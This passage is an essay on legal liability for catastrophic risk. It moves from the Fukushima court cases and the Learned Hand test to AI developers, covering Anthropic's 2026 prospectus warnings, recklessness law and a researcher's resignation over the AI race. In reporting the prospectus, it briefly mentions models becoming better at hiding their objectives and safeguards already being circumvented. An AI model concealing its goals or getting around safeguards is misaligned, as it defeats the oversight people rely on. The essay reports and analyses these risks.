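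Justice Koichi Kusano joined the decision but thought the prosecution should have focused on TEPCO's failure to report the 2008 estimate promptly. He thought TEPCO had a duty to do so, and it waited more than two years and ten months. The minister responsible for electricity could order a plant to meet safety standards. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until they met those standards. If TEPCO had reported the estimate in 2008 and the minister had ordered protection without delay, the endangered reactors would all have been shut down when the tsunami came. Kusano thought the failure to report could perhaps have supported a conviction, but nobody had charged the defendants with it.

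He admitted that the minister might not have given the order, and the regulator's record gives some reason to doubt that the minister would have. In August 2002 the regulator had asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami implied by the forecast. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, later passed on a seismologist's account of the disagreements behind the forecast, and offered to include the forecast in a research program instead. The regulator did not object.

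### The shareholders' suit

The other case began in 2012, when TEPCO shareholders sued directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO rather than to the evacuees. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay 13.321 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. The sum consisted of 7.08 trillion for compensating victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning the plant. Nuclear Engineering International describes the award as probably the largest ever made by a Japanese court. The court found that a fifth director, Akio Komori, had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was too late to prevent the accident.

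The District Court considered the forecast scientifically reliable because the country's leading earthquake researchers had produced it. The court called Muto's decision to commission a study instead of acting "unforgivable", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It held, in the shareholders' favor, that the directors did not need to foresee a wave as large as the actual one, only a wave above 10 meters, since even that could cut off all power. But it also held that the directors were liable only if the danger was concrete enough to oblige them to act at once. The court reasoned that if a wave above 10 meters might arrive on any day, running an unprotected plant while workers built a wall would be intolerable, and the directors would have had to order a shutdown.

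The court also considered the consequences of a shutdown. The calculation showed flooding at TEPCO's nearby Fukushima Daini plant too, so both plants would have had to close. Together they supplied about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.9 to 11.2 yen for fuel burned in thermal plants. The directors would have needed evidence strong enough to justify closure even to people who cared mostly about the power supply, and the court thought that a forecast graded C was not enough. It added that nobody, including the engineers who had proposed the wall, had felt the danger was pressing. Other utilities and outside experts had accepted Muto's plan.

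The shareholders had proposed cheaper precautions, such as an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). According to the judgment, they also proposed making the buildings watertight, which they said would take about two years. The High Court replied that engineers before 2011 relied mainly on keeping water off a site and would not have trusted sealed doors alone against water more than five meters deep. In any case, TEPCO would have had to close the plant during the work.

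That reply is not entirely convincing, because another company took partial measures. Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant farther south, began work in December 2008 on waterproof doors, shutters and barriers, and finished an embankment in 2009. It designed these partly with the forecast in mind and did not wait for the Society of Civil Engineers. The High Court discounted the example because the waterproofing was inadequate and the company had not acted out of a belief that disaster was near. Still, the example shows that a utility could respond to the same uncertain forecast by adding some protection, without shutting down its plant or waiting for further study.

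In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the law professor Hamabe sides with the District Court. He points out that civil liability requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and that the directors had received the information they needed. He fears that the reversal will teach directors that they can neglect precautions without consequences. The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court. The High Court itself said courts should consider a stricter standard for nuclear directors from now on, one that would require them to act on a less specific danger.

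### The Learned Hand test

Neither Japanese court used a formula, but one from American law helps to show where they disagreed. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the federal judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board, hit a tanker and sunk. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on the barge, he compared the burden of that precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, the test is best written with the reduction in probability, ΔP. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

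B < ΔP × L

Suppose a company can spend $50 million on a safeguard that removes a one in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss. The safeguard is worth 0.0001 × $1 trillion, or $100 million, which is twice its cost. The company is negligent if it omits the safeguard, even though there is a 99.99% chance that the loss would not occur without it.

The safeguard is worth buying at any probability above one in 20,000, so an executive cannot answer the charge just by saying that the disaster was unlikely. The executive would have to show that the probability was lower than that, that the safeguard would have removed only a small part of the risk, or that the safeguard cost more than it was worth. If the chance was one in a million, the safeguard was worth only $1 million and the company could reasonably refuse to buy it.

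The same test can be applied very roughly to Fukushima, using the District Court's 13.3 trillion yen as the loss. The forecast's 6% chance of an earthquake over 30 years is about one in 500 per year. If every such earthquake had flooded the plant, which overstates the danger, the expected loss was about 27 billion yen a year. A study that TEPCO received in 2004 estimated the chance of a 10-meter wave at reactor 4 at just under one in 100,000 per year, which lowers the expected loss to about 130 million yen a year. The two plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so replacing their output with fuel-burning generation would have cost more than 400 billion yen annually. A long shutdown therefore fails the test at either probability, because it would have cost far more than the expected loss.

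Permanent measures that removed the whole risk over 30 years would have been worth up to 800 billion yen at the forecast's odds, but only about 4 billion at the odds in TEPCO's study. Whether TEPCO should have paid for a wall or watertight buildings therefore depends on which estimate one believes. The calculation also leaves out the deaths and the harm that money cannot repair. Reporting the estimate to the regulator would have cost almost nothing, so even a small chance that the regulator would act was enough to justify it. By this test, the failure to report, which Kusano identified, was the clearest failure in the case.

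The High Court weighed the scale of a nuclear accident against the need for electricity. Under Hand's test, a larger possible loss makes a precaution necessary at a lower probability, but in the High Court's reasoning it had almost the opposite effect. The court reasoned that a meltdown would be so terrible that only a shutdown would be an adequate precaution, and that a shutdown was such a heavy burden that the directors needed stronger evidence before they had to do anything.

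Courts can also reject a claim, or acquit, without disagreeing with Hand, because the parties may dispute the probability his test requires. Suppose that in the example of the $50 million safeguard, one expert puts the chance at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, and a judge finds them equally credible. The average is about one in 20,000, which makes the safeguard worth $50.5 million, just over its cost. A company deciding in advance should probably take that average seriously. A judge may instead conclude that the claimant has not proved the higher estimate is right. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

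Disputed evidence about a risk is therefore a good reason not to convict executives after a disaster, but executives should not apply the standard of a criminal trial when they decide whether to protect a plant. Newsday reported that the criminal case ended because the judges thought a tsunami of that size unforeseeable. For someone deciding whether to build a wall, doubt about a very low estimate is mostly a reason to raise the estimate, as Ord and his colleagues argued. TEPCO commissioned a second study of the odds in 2009 and received it a few weeks after the accident. It put the chance of a 10-meter wave at just under one in 10,000 per year, about ten times the earlier figure.

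### Who paid

Japan's nuclear compensation law concentrates liability on a reactor's operator and makes it liable without fault, so the evacuees did not have to prove that anyone at TEPCO could have foreseen the tsunami. The High Court relied on the same law in ruling for the directors. It reasoned that legislators had made an exception to the fault principle for operators, and that judges should not extend it to individuals by loosening the foreseeability requirement. The court accepted that the directors bore a heavy "social responsibility" for the damage but found that they were not legally liable.

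By September 2021 TEPCO had agreed to pay victims about 7.1 trillion yen. In its January 2026 business plan, the company expects the total to reach 13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). It had spent almost 2 trillion yen on decommissioning by March 2024. Lawsuits continue. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reported that in September an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 evacuees who had sought 2.9 billion from the company and the state. More than 12,000 people have joined similar suits, and over 20,000 still cannot return home.

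Hamabe notes that TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without state help. The government passes money to it through a public corporation and expects to recover it over several decades. In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that recovery would take until fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and 15 years longer if TEPCO's share price stays where it is (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026). TEPCO announced a further round of assistance on November 25.

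Taxpayers are advancing the money for the payments, which TEPCO owes, but the state has no legal liability for the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in the state's favor in 2022, with one of four judges dissenting, and later courts have followed that ruling. The Tokyo High Court held in *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024) that, whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, nobody had shown that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident. The executives who put off the protection also owe nothing.

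Even if the 2022 award had survived, the four directors could have paid little of it, since an equal share came to more than 3 trillion yen each. Defendants who cannot pay the damages they owe are called judgment-proof, and the threat of damages does not fully deter them. When Katsumata died, all but one of his heirs renounced the inheritance, and the last accepted it on terms that limit liability to the value of his estate.

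Personal liability is therefore useful mainly as a deterrent, and a sum large enough to ruin a director would deter about as well as 13 trillion yen. It also affects executives, whom the company's liability may not reach. TEPCO's payments fall on its shareholders, its customers and the state, and the executives who decide whether to build a seawall may have retired by the time a tsunami comes. Hamabe also finds it hard to see why those who ran the company should be safe from bankruptcy when the accident ruined many farmers and business owners.

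### What would carry over to AI executives

The closest equivalent of the 15.7-meter estimate would be an internal test showing that a particular model could help someone cause mass deaths. An executive who released the model anyway while commissioning more research would be in much the same position as Muto. The executive could argue that experts disagreed about the test, that regulators had raised no objection and that competitors were doing the same. The Japanese courts gave weight to similar arguments.

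Unlike TEPCO's executives, an AI executive might also have to explain her own public estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, but these would not settle a case by themselves. The judges in Tokyo wanted evidence that a wave above a certain height would reach a particular plant. A general estimate of the risk from AI does not show which model would cause the harm or which safeguard would have stopped it. A claimant would do best with both a public estimate, to show that the executive took the danger seriously, and an internal finding that pointed to a specific precaution.

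The argument about electricity is much weaker for AI. TEPCO had a legal duty to keep the power on, but developers have no comparable duty to release a new model. Delay would still reduce revenue and postpone benefits, and withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks already rely on would do more damage. A developer also creates the system that may do the harm, whereas TEPCO failed to guard against the sea. However, seismologists had 400 years of records and still could not persuade the courts. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, so the probability of one will be even easier to dispute.

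American company law would probably protect executives more than Japanese law does. Hamabe compares the District Court's approach with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of an ice cream maker to proceed after contaminated products killed three people. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, such claims require bad faith, such as making no real effort to monitor a central risk. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness. A director who set up a safety committee, read its reports and made a poor decision would be hard to sue.

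Fukushima's victims could still seek compensation from TEPCO even though the case against its executives failed. If an AI developer is liable only for negligence, the same dispute over whether the disaster was foreseeable could defeat claims against both the company and its executives. This is one reason some legislators want strict liability.

Kusano's duty to report is the easiest part of the Fukushima cases to apply to AI. An executive who thinks an alarming result needs more study can send it to a regulator on the same day they commission the study. But reporting will prevent a disaster only if the regulator can order a safeguard and is willing to do so.

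## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus and its warning of existential risk

Unlike TEPCO's executives, who kept an alarming estimate from the regulator for more than two years, Anthropic published its warning in a legal document. If a warning can relieve a developer of responsibility, this one should be a good candidate. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of share sales, so that it could sell shares to the public for the first time. The main part of such a filing is the prospectus, in which a company must tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could endanger humanity. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares, as reported in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

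### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, more than four times as many as Meta included when it went public. In the sentence that drew the most attention, Anthropic says concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic says the danger is greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponizes such systems, or lets them run largely on their own.

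Other passages in the filing make the conditions in that sentence look less remote, although the sentence does not predict that Anthropic's models will kill anyone. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone developing chemical or biological weapons. The models do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.

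A month before the public filing, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, citing Reuters, reported Anthropic's warning that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an AI agent causes harm. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also promised some unlimited indemnities, which are commitments to cover another party's losses with no cap.

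The passage on insurance matters most to potential victims. Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would cause a loss of about $13 trillion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), enough to pay about 1% of that loss.

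OpenAI confidentially submitted its own draft in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The regulator reviews a confidential draft before investors can see it, so the June draft has no public wording to compare with Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, complains that Anthropic plays down existential risk and mentions it only briefly and in the passive voice. The phrase "Concerns have been raised" does distance the company from the belief, since it would be true even if everyone in charge thought the concerns were silly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, was much blunter in September: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted by The State of AI, a website about the industry. In the company's defense, a prospectus has to contain statements its directors can support in court, and nobody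 can document a probability of extinction.

### The probabilities developers have stated

Anthropic did not give investors a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction. Several people who build AI have publicly given estimates, but not all of the same event.

| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization | 10–25% |
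| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | June 2023 | AI threatens humanity | No number; "preposterously ridiculous" |

Amodei's range of 10 to 25% covers more than the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is how Nolan describes it. On the podcast where he gave the range, Amodei combined model failures, misuse by people or governments, conflict over AI, and a society that cannot cope. Many of those outcomes would leave survivors, so his estimate for extinction alone could be well below 25%. Hubinger's is the only estimate in the table with a deadline.

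These are personal estimates about the whole future of AI. When a company assesses one of its own models, it usually reports a much lower risk. In October 2025, for instance, Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". This is consistent with Amodei's 25%, since a model can be safe today mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm. But a company's low estimate for its current model does not cover the models it plans to build next.

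### What a warning does

A warning in a prospectus protects the company against shareholder lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a serious misstatement or omission in a registration statement, generally without having to show that the company meant to deceive them. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November can hardly complain later that the company didn't mention existential risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Brian Mulberry, a market strategist, who praised the rules for letting people decide whether to take part.

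Warning investors about a risk does not mean that anyone else has accepted it. Suppose a fireworks company tells its shareholders that its warehouse might explode. Shareholders who dislike the risk can sell. The family next door may read about the warning in the newspaper, but they have not agreed to the risk, and if they sued, the company could not defend itself by saying that it had told its investors. The family could at least move, but nobody can move away from a risk of extinction, including investors who decline to buy the shares.

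Many people save for retirement through funds that buy every large listed company, so they may come to own Anthropic shares without choosing them or seeing the prospectus. Before the sale, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of the danger to Americans' retirement savings and argued that the risks "demand greater scrutiny".

Her intervention also shows that a warning can be useful to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders likewise cites what developers admit about the danger when he calls for a pause on advanced AI, and his case would be harder to make if they had kept quiet. Still, people do not consent to a risk just because they can campaign against it. At most, the warning gives them a better chance of refusing the risk through their government.

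In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, the business scholar Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers harm to the public only where it might harm Anthropic too. When the company discusses models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, for example, it lists the consequences as more safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business. Chakravorti found only one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills.

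This is partly a complaint about what a prospectus is for, since the law requires companies to describe risks to the investment. Chakravorti accepts that and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would set out the costs to third parties and who can overrule the AI. Anthropic already has a related duty as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its stockholders on how it has served that benefit and those interests. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so being harmed by one of Anthropic's models would not give a person the right to sue under it.

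### Should candor count against a developer?

Outside the securities laws, a warning can worsen a company's legal position because it is evidence that the company knew about the danger. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Unfortunately, this means a developer might do better by saying nothing. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to include such extreme existential warnings. If so, SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI and sold shares to the public before Anthropic did, gave its investors no comparable warning, although Musk has estimated the risk at as much as 20%.

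Anthropic's defenders can fairly argue that courts should not reward this kind of silence. A company spokesperson said in September that Anthropic had "always been transparent" about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The public needs to know what developers believe, and developers will stop telling them if every honest remark is used against them in court. American law recognizes a similar problem with repairs. If a shop fixes a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, partly because owners might otherwise leave stairs broken.

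A similar rule for warnings would go too far, because a repair removes a danger, while a company can publish a warning and change nothing. If warnings could never be used as evidence, a developer could announce that its model might kill millions, release it the next day, and keep the announcement out of court. It would be better to require every developer to disclose what it believes about the risks, so that none gains an advantage by staying silent, and to judge each one mainly by the precautions it took. Silence also protects a company less than it may hope, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand internal emails and test results, which may show what the executives knew more clearly than any interview.

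### The legal test of recklessness

A warning matters most to a charge of recklessness. The usual American definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template from the American Law Institute that many states have drawn on for their criminal laws. Under the code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Outside criminal law, Illinois SB 3444 would make a developer's liability for a catastrophe depend partly on whether the developer was reckless.

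**Conscious disregard** requires the developer to be aware of the risk. This distinguishes recklessness from negligence, which under the code covers people who should have been aware of a risk but were not. Someone who sincerely shares LeCun's view therefore can't be reckless about extinction, though he could be negligent if the view is unreasonable. Amodei could not plausibly deny being aware of the risk. His estimate also matters more than Hubinger's for the company's own guilt, because under the code a corporation's liability for a serious crime generally depends on its board and senior managers.

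Being aware of a risk does not by itself amount to disregarding it. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous capabilities and sometimes restricts them, and a jury could reasonably conclude that it takes the danger seriously. But precautions do not rule out disregard, because a company can take them and still choose to run the risk, like a driver who knows his brakes are failing and only slows down a little.

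In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that a risk can be substantial even if its probability is well below 50%. Nathan Hall, a trained ski racer who worked at the Vail resort, skied straight down a steep, bumpy slope at high speed, lost control, and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. A lower court had thrown out the charge of reckless manslaughter on the ground that a substantial risk had to be more likely than not. The Supreme Court sent the case to trial, explaining that courts should consider the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. It gave the example of a person who loads one chamber of a revolver, points the gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial even though the chance is no better than one in six.

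The risk in Russian roulette is one in six, or about 17%, which is less than Amodei's 25% and within Musk's range. These figures alone do not show that the developers have admitted to taking a comparable risk, because the test in the code is the risk from the defendant's own conduct. The person with the revolver creates the whole risk by pulling the trigger once, whereas Amodei and Musk were talking about everything the world might do with AI.

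If one company accounts for a fifth of Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over 20 models, each model carries a risk of about one in 1,000. Both assumptions are invented, and the true share could be far smaller or larger. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. If courts consider the size of the harm, as they should under *Hall*, that risk is surely substantial. A prosecutor's main difficulty would be proving how large the risk was for a particular model.

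The Supreme Court decided only that the evidence against Hall was strong enough for a trial. A jury later convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime, and he received 90 days in jail.

Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, so the same act can be reckless or proper depending on why someone does it. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 30% chance of killing the patient if the patient would otherwise die. A developer charged with recklessness would point to the expected benefits, which could be enormous. Pointing out that other companies took the same risk would be a weaker defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though few tugboat owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

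The code also makes it a crime to recklessly endanger another person, even if no one is injured, so a prosecutor could in principle act before a catastrophe. But the crime is only a misdemeanor, and using it against a company for developing AI would be very different from the cases its drafters had in mind.

### Could the benefits justify the risk?

Anthropic told investors that AI, if managed well, could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI immediately prevented half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, it would save 30 million lives a year. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and it would take nearly 27 years to save that many lives. At a 1% chance, it would take less than three years. On these numbers, a developer could plausibly argue that building advanced AI is better than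 never building it.

But developers could also build it later and more carefully, so the benefit of going ahead now is only the benefit of not waiting. Under the same generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance above 10%, that is a small reduction to expect from a year of safety research.

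The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out wars or pandemics that AI might help prevent, which would weaken the case. Its most doubtful assumption is that the delay makes the world safer. If one company waits while its competitors carry on, the risk may hardly change, and the benefits of waiting would then shrink.

The surgeon also differs from the developer because the surgeon's patient gets the benefit and has usually agreed to the operation. Criminal law does not always require that the people put at risk benefit or consent. An ambulance driver may endanger pedestrians to save a stranger. But society has decided that ambulances may speed, has set rules for how they do it, and can change those rules. A developer that decides the benefits of its models outweigh a risk to everyone is both taking the risk and deciding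 whether it is allowed.

### Naming the risk and going ahead

Under the coherence test, a company that names a catastrophic risk, calls it unlikely, and goes ahead cannot present a 75% chance of a wonderful future as the reason to invest while treating the other 25% as too remote to answer for. Amodei gave both figures together and does not treat the danger as negligible. He is therefore more consistent than an executive who mentions only the cures, but he also can't use improbability as an excuse.

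Anthropic's warnings also have to be consistent with what it tells customers. It has said that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and it told investors that those safeguards are incomplete. Both statements can be true, because the best safeguards in an industry can still be inadequate, but a customer who heard only the first might not realize that. Anthropic passes this part of the test only if it tells customers that its safeguards are incomplete as clearly as it told investors.

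Anthropic's promises about speed are harder to reconcile with its prospectus. When trading began on November 19, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He says the company will host outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The campaigner Max Tegmark accuses AI leaders of warning the public about the same process they advertise to investors as a competitive advantage.

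EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay or withhold a model for safety reasons and that this could hurt its competitive position. Shareholders therefore have little ground to complain if it keeps Amodei's promise. But a company that expects delay to hurt it has a strong motive to conclude early that a model is safe enough, so someone without shares in the company should help make that decision.

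## A researcher's resignation and the argument that someone else would build it

On September 8, 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and announced it on X. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he now thought the technology might kill everyone. Several senior colleagues agreed about the danger but stayed, mainly because they thought less careful people would build AI if careful people stopped.

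### What Coxon said and who answered him

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

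Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. Queally (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. He left because he no longer believed that any company could do this work responsibly.

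Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He stays because he hopes safety research will make extinction less likely. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building.

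Coxon had talked to many colleagues before he left. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he describes an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible.

Employees of several frontier developers had already asked for help publicly in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28. Within days it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

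Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reprints a rough count of signers from the first evening: 546 from Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The signers included an unusual number of senior people.

### The case for taking part

The best argument for staying rests on the assumption that someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does. A careful company with leading models can study their dangers directly. It can show that a safeguard works, which makes it harder for rivals to call the safeguard impossible, and governments are likely to listen to it. If it withdrew, its customers, computing power and staff would go to companies that care less about safety. Taking part therefore lowers the total risk, while withdrawing would only spare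 the company direct involvement in any harm and leave everyone else in more danger.

Amodei has made roughly this argument. He told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology, which would also make a bad outcome much more likely. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 quotes the remark in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026).

Elon Musk has given a much weaker version of this argument. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, quotes his explanation for entering the race, "you can either be a spectator or a participant". If the result is the same either way, Musk has at most an excuse for joining. Amodei needs much more than that. He has to show that others could easily replace Anthropic in building AI but could not easily replace the care it takes.

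Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% without the firm. The firm's care removes one percentage point, but its added competition makes everyone hurry and contributes two. The risk after it joins is

10% − 1% + 2% = 11%

With eight billion people alive, the extra percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the firm's care removed three points instead, joining would reduce the risk to 9% and the firm would have done a great deal of good. The original 10% doesn't affect this comparison, so a developer can't justify taking part just by stressing how dangerous the race already is. It has to show that its care removes more risk than its competition adds.

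Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The baseline is a matter of personal judgment, as the spread of developers' estimates shows. A firm can list its safeguards, but it can't say how many percentage points of risk they remove or what a rival would have done in its place. How careful a firm is can also change. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February.

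Some evidence suggests that the added competition is real, but none shows how large it is. A TIME profile of the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever counted at least three companies that insiders had founded to build superintelligence more safely than their competitors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The race sped up with each new entrant, though it might have done so anyway because AI was becoming profitable. That three companies were founded on the same belief also suggests that founders easily come to see themselves as more careful than their competitors.

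A week after resigning, Coxon more specifically accused Anthropic of having largely set off the latest race, over recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors), because its leaders thought the race was inevitable. He said OpenAI then had to drop projects such as its video generator, Sora, to keep up. If he is right, Anthropic's belief that someone else would start the race helped bring the race about. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he was well placed to notice, but he is only one witness, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to drop Sora.

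A firm that was wrong to enter should not necessarily leave now. If the invented firm closed, the world would lose the care that had lowered the risk by one percentage point. Its rivals are already hurrying and would slow down only a little, which might undo half a point of the risk the firm added by entering. The risk would therefore rise from 11% to 11.5%. The firm should stay, much as someone who has started a fire should help put it out, but it can hardly ask for credit for having joined.

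Reporters often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do. But an executive who fears extinction would presumably prefer to stop if everyone else stopped. Game theorists call that situation an assurance game, in which distrust keeps the players racing. Since they would all rather stop together, they can be blamed for not trying to build trust. By that standard, Amodei's signature on the July letter counts in his favor, but if Coxon is right that Anthropic's leaders don't believe negotiations between governments could succeed, that counts against them.

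A company can also pause development on its own for a short time. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had halted some development over safety concerns, then resumed it after adding safeguards. It is unclear whether either could stop for a year.

### Does it matter that someone else would do it?

Philosophers were arguing about replaceability long before AI companies existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will do the research with more enthusiasm.

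If only results matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons work would go more slowly. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. A theory that makes George equally responsible for whatever the other chemist would do, he thought, leaves no room for George's integrity, meaning the commitments around which he has built his life. Critics find this self-indulgent, because George would be keeping to his principles even if his refusal meant that more people died of nerve gas.

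Coxon seems to agree with Williams. He said that Anthropic's leaders were wrong to rely on consequentialist reasoning, which judges acts by their results, and that if a race is inevitable, you should not take part in it.

Even by consequentialist standards, George's decision is much easier than a developer's. Williams tells us what the other chemist would do, while Amodei has to guess what his rivals would do. George would also do good by working slowly, but a company has to stay at the front to get the influence that justifies its participation, which means doing the dangerous work about as fast as the rival it fears.

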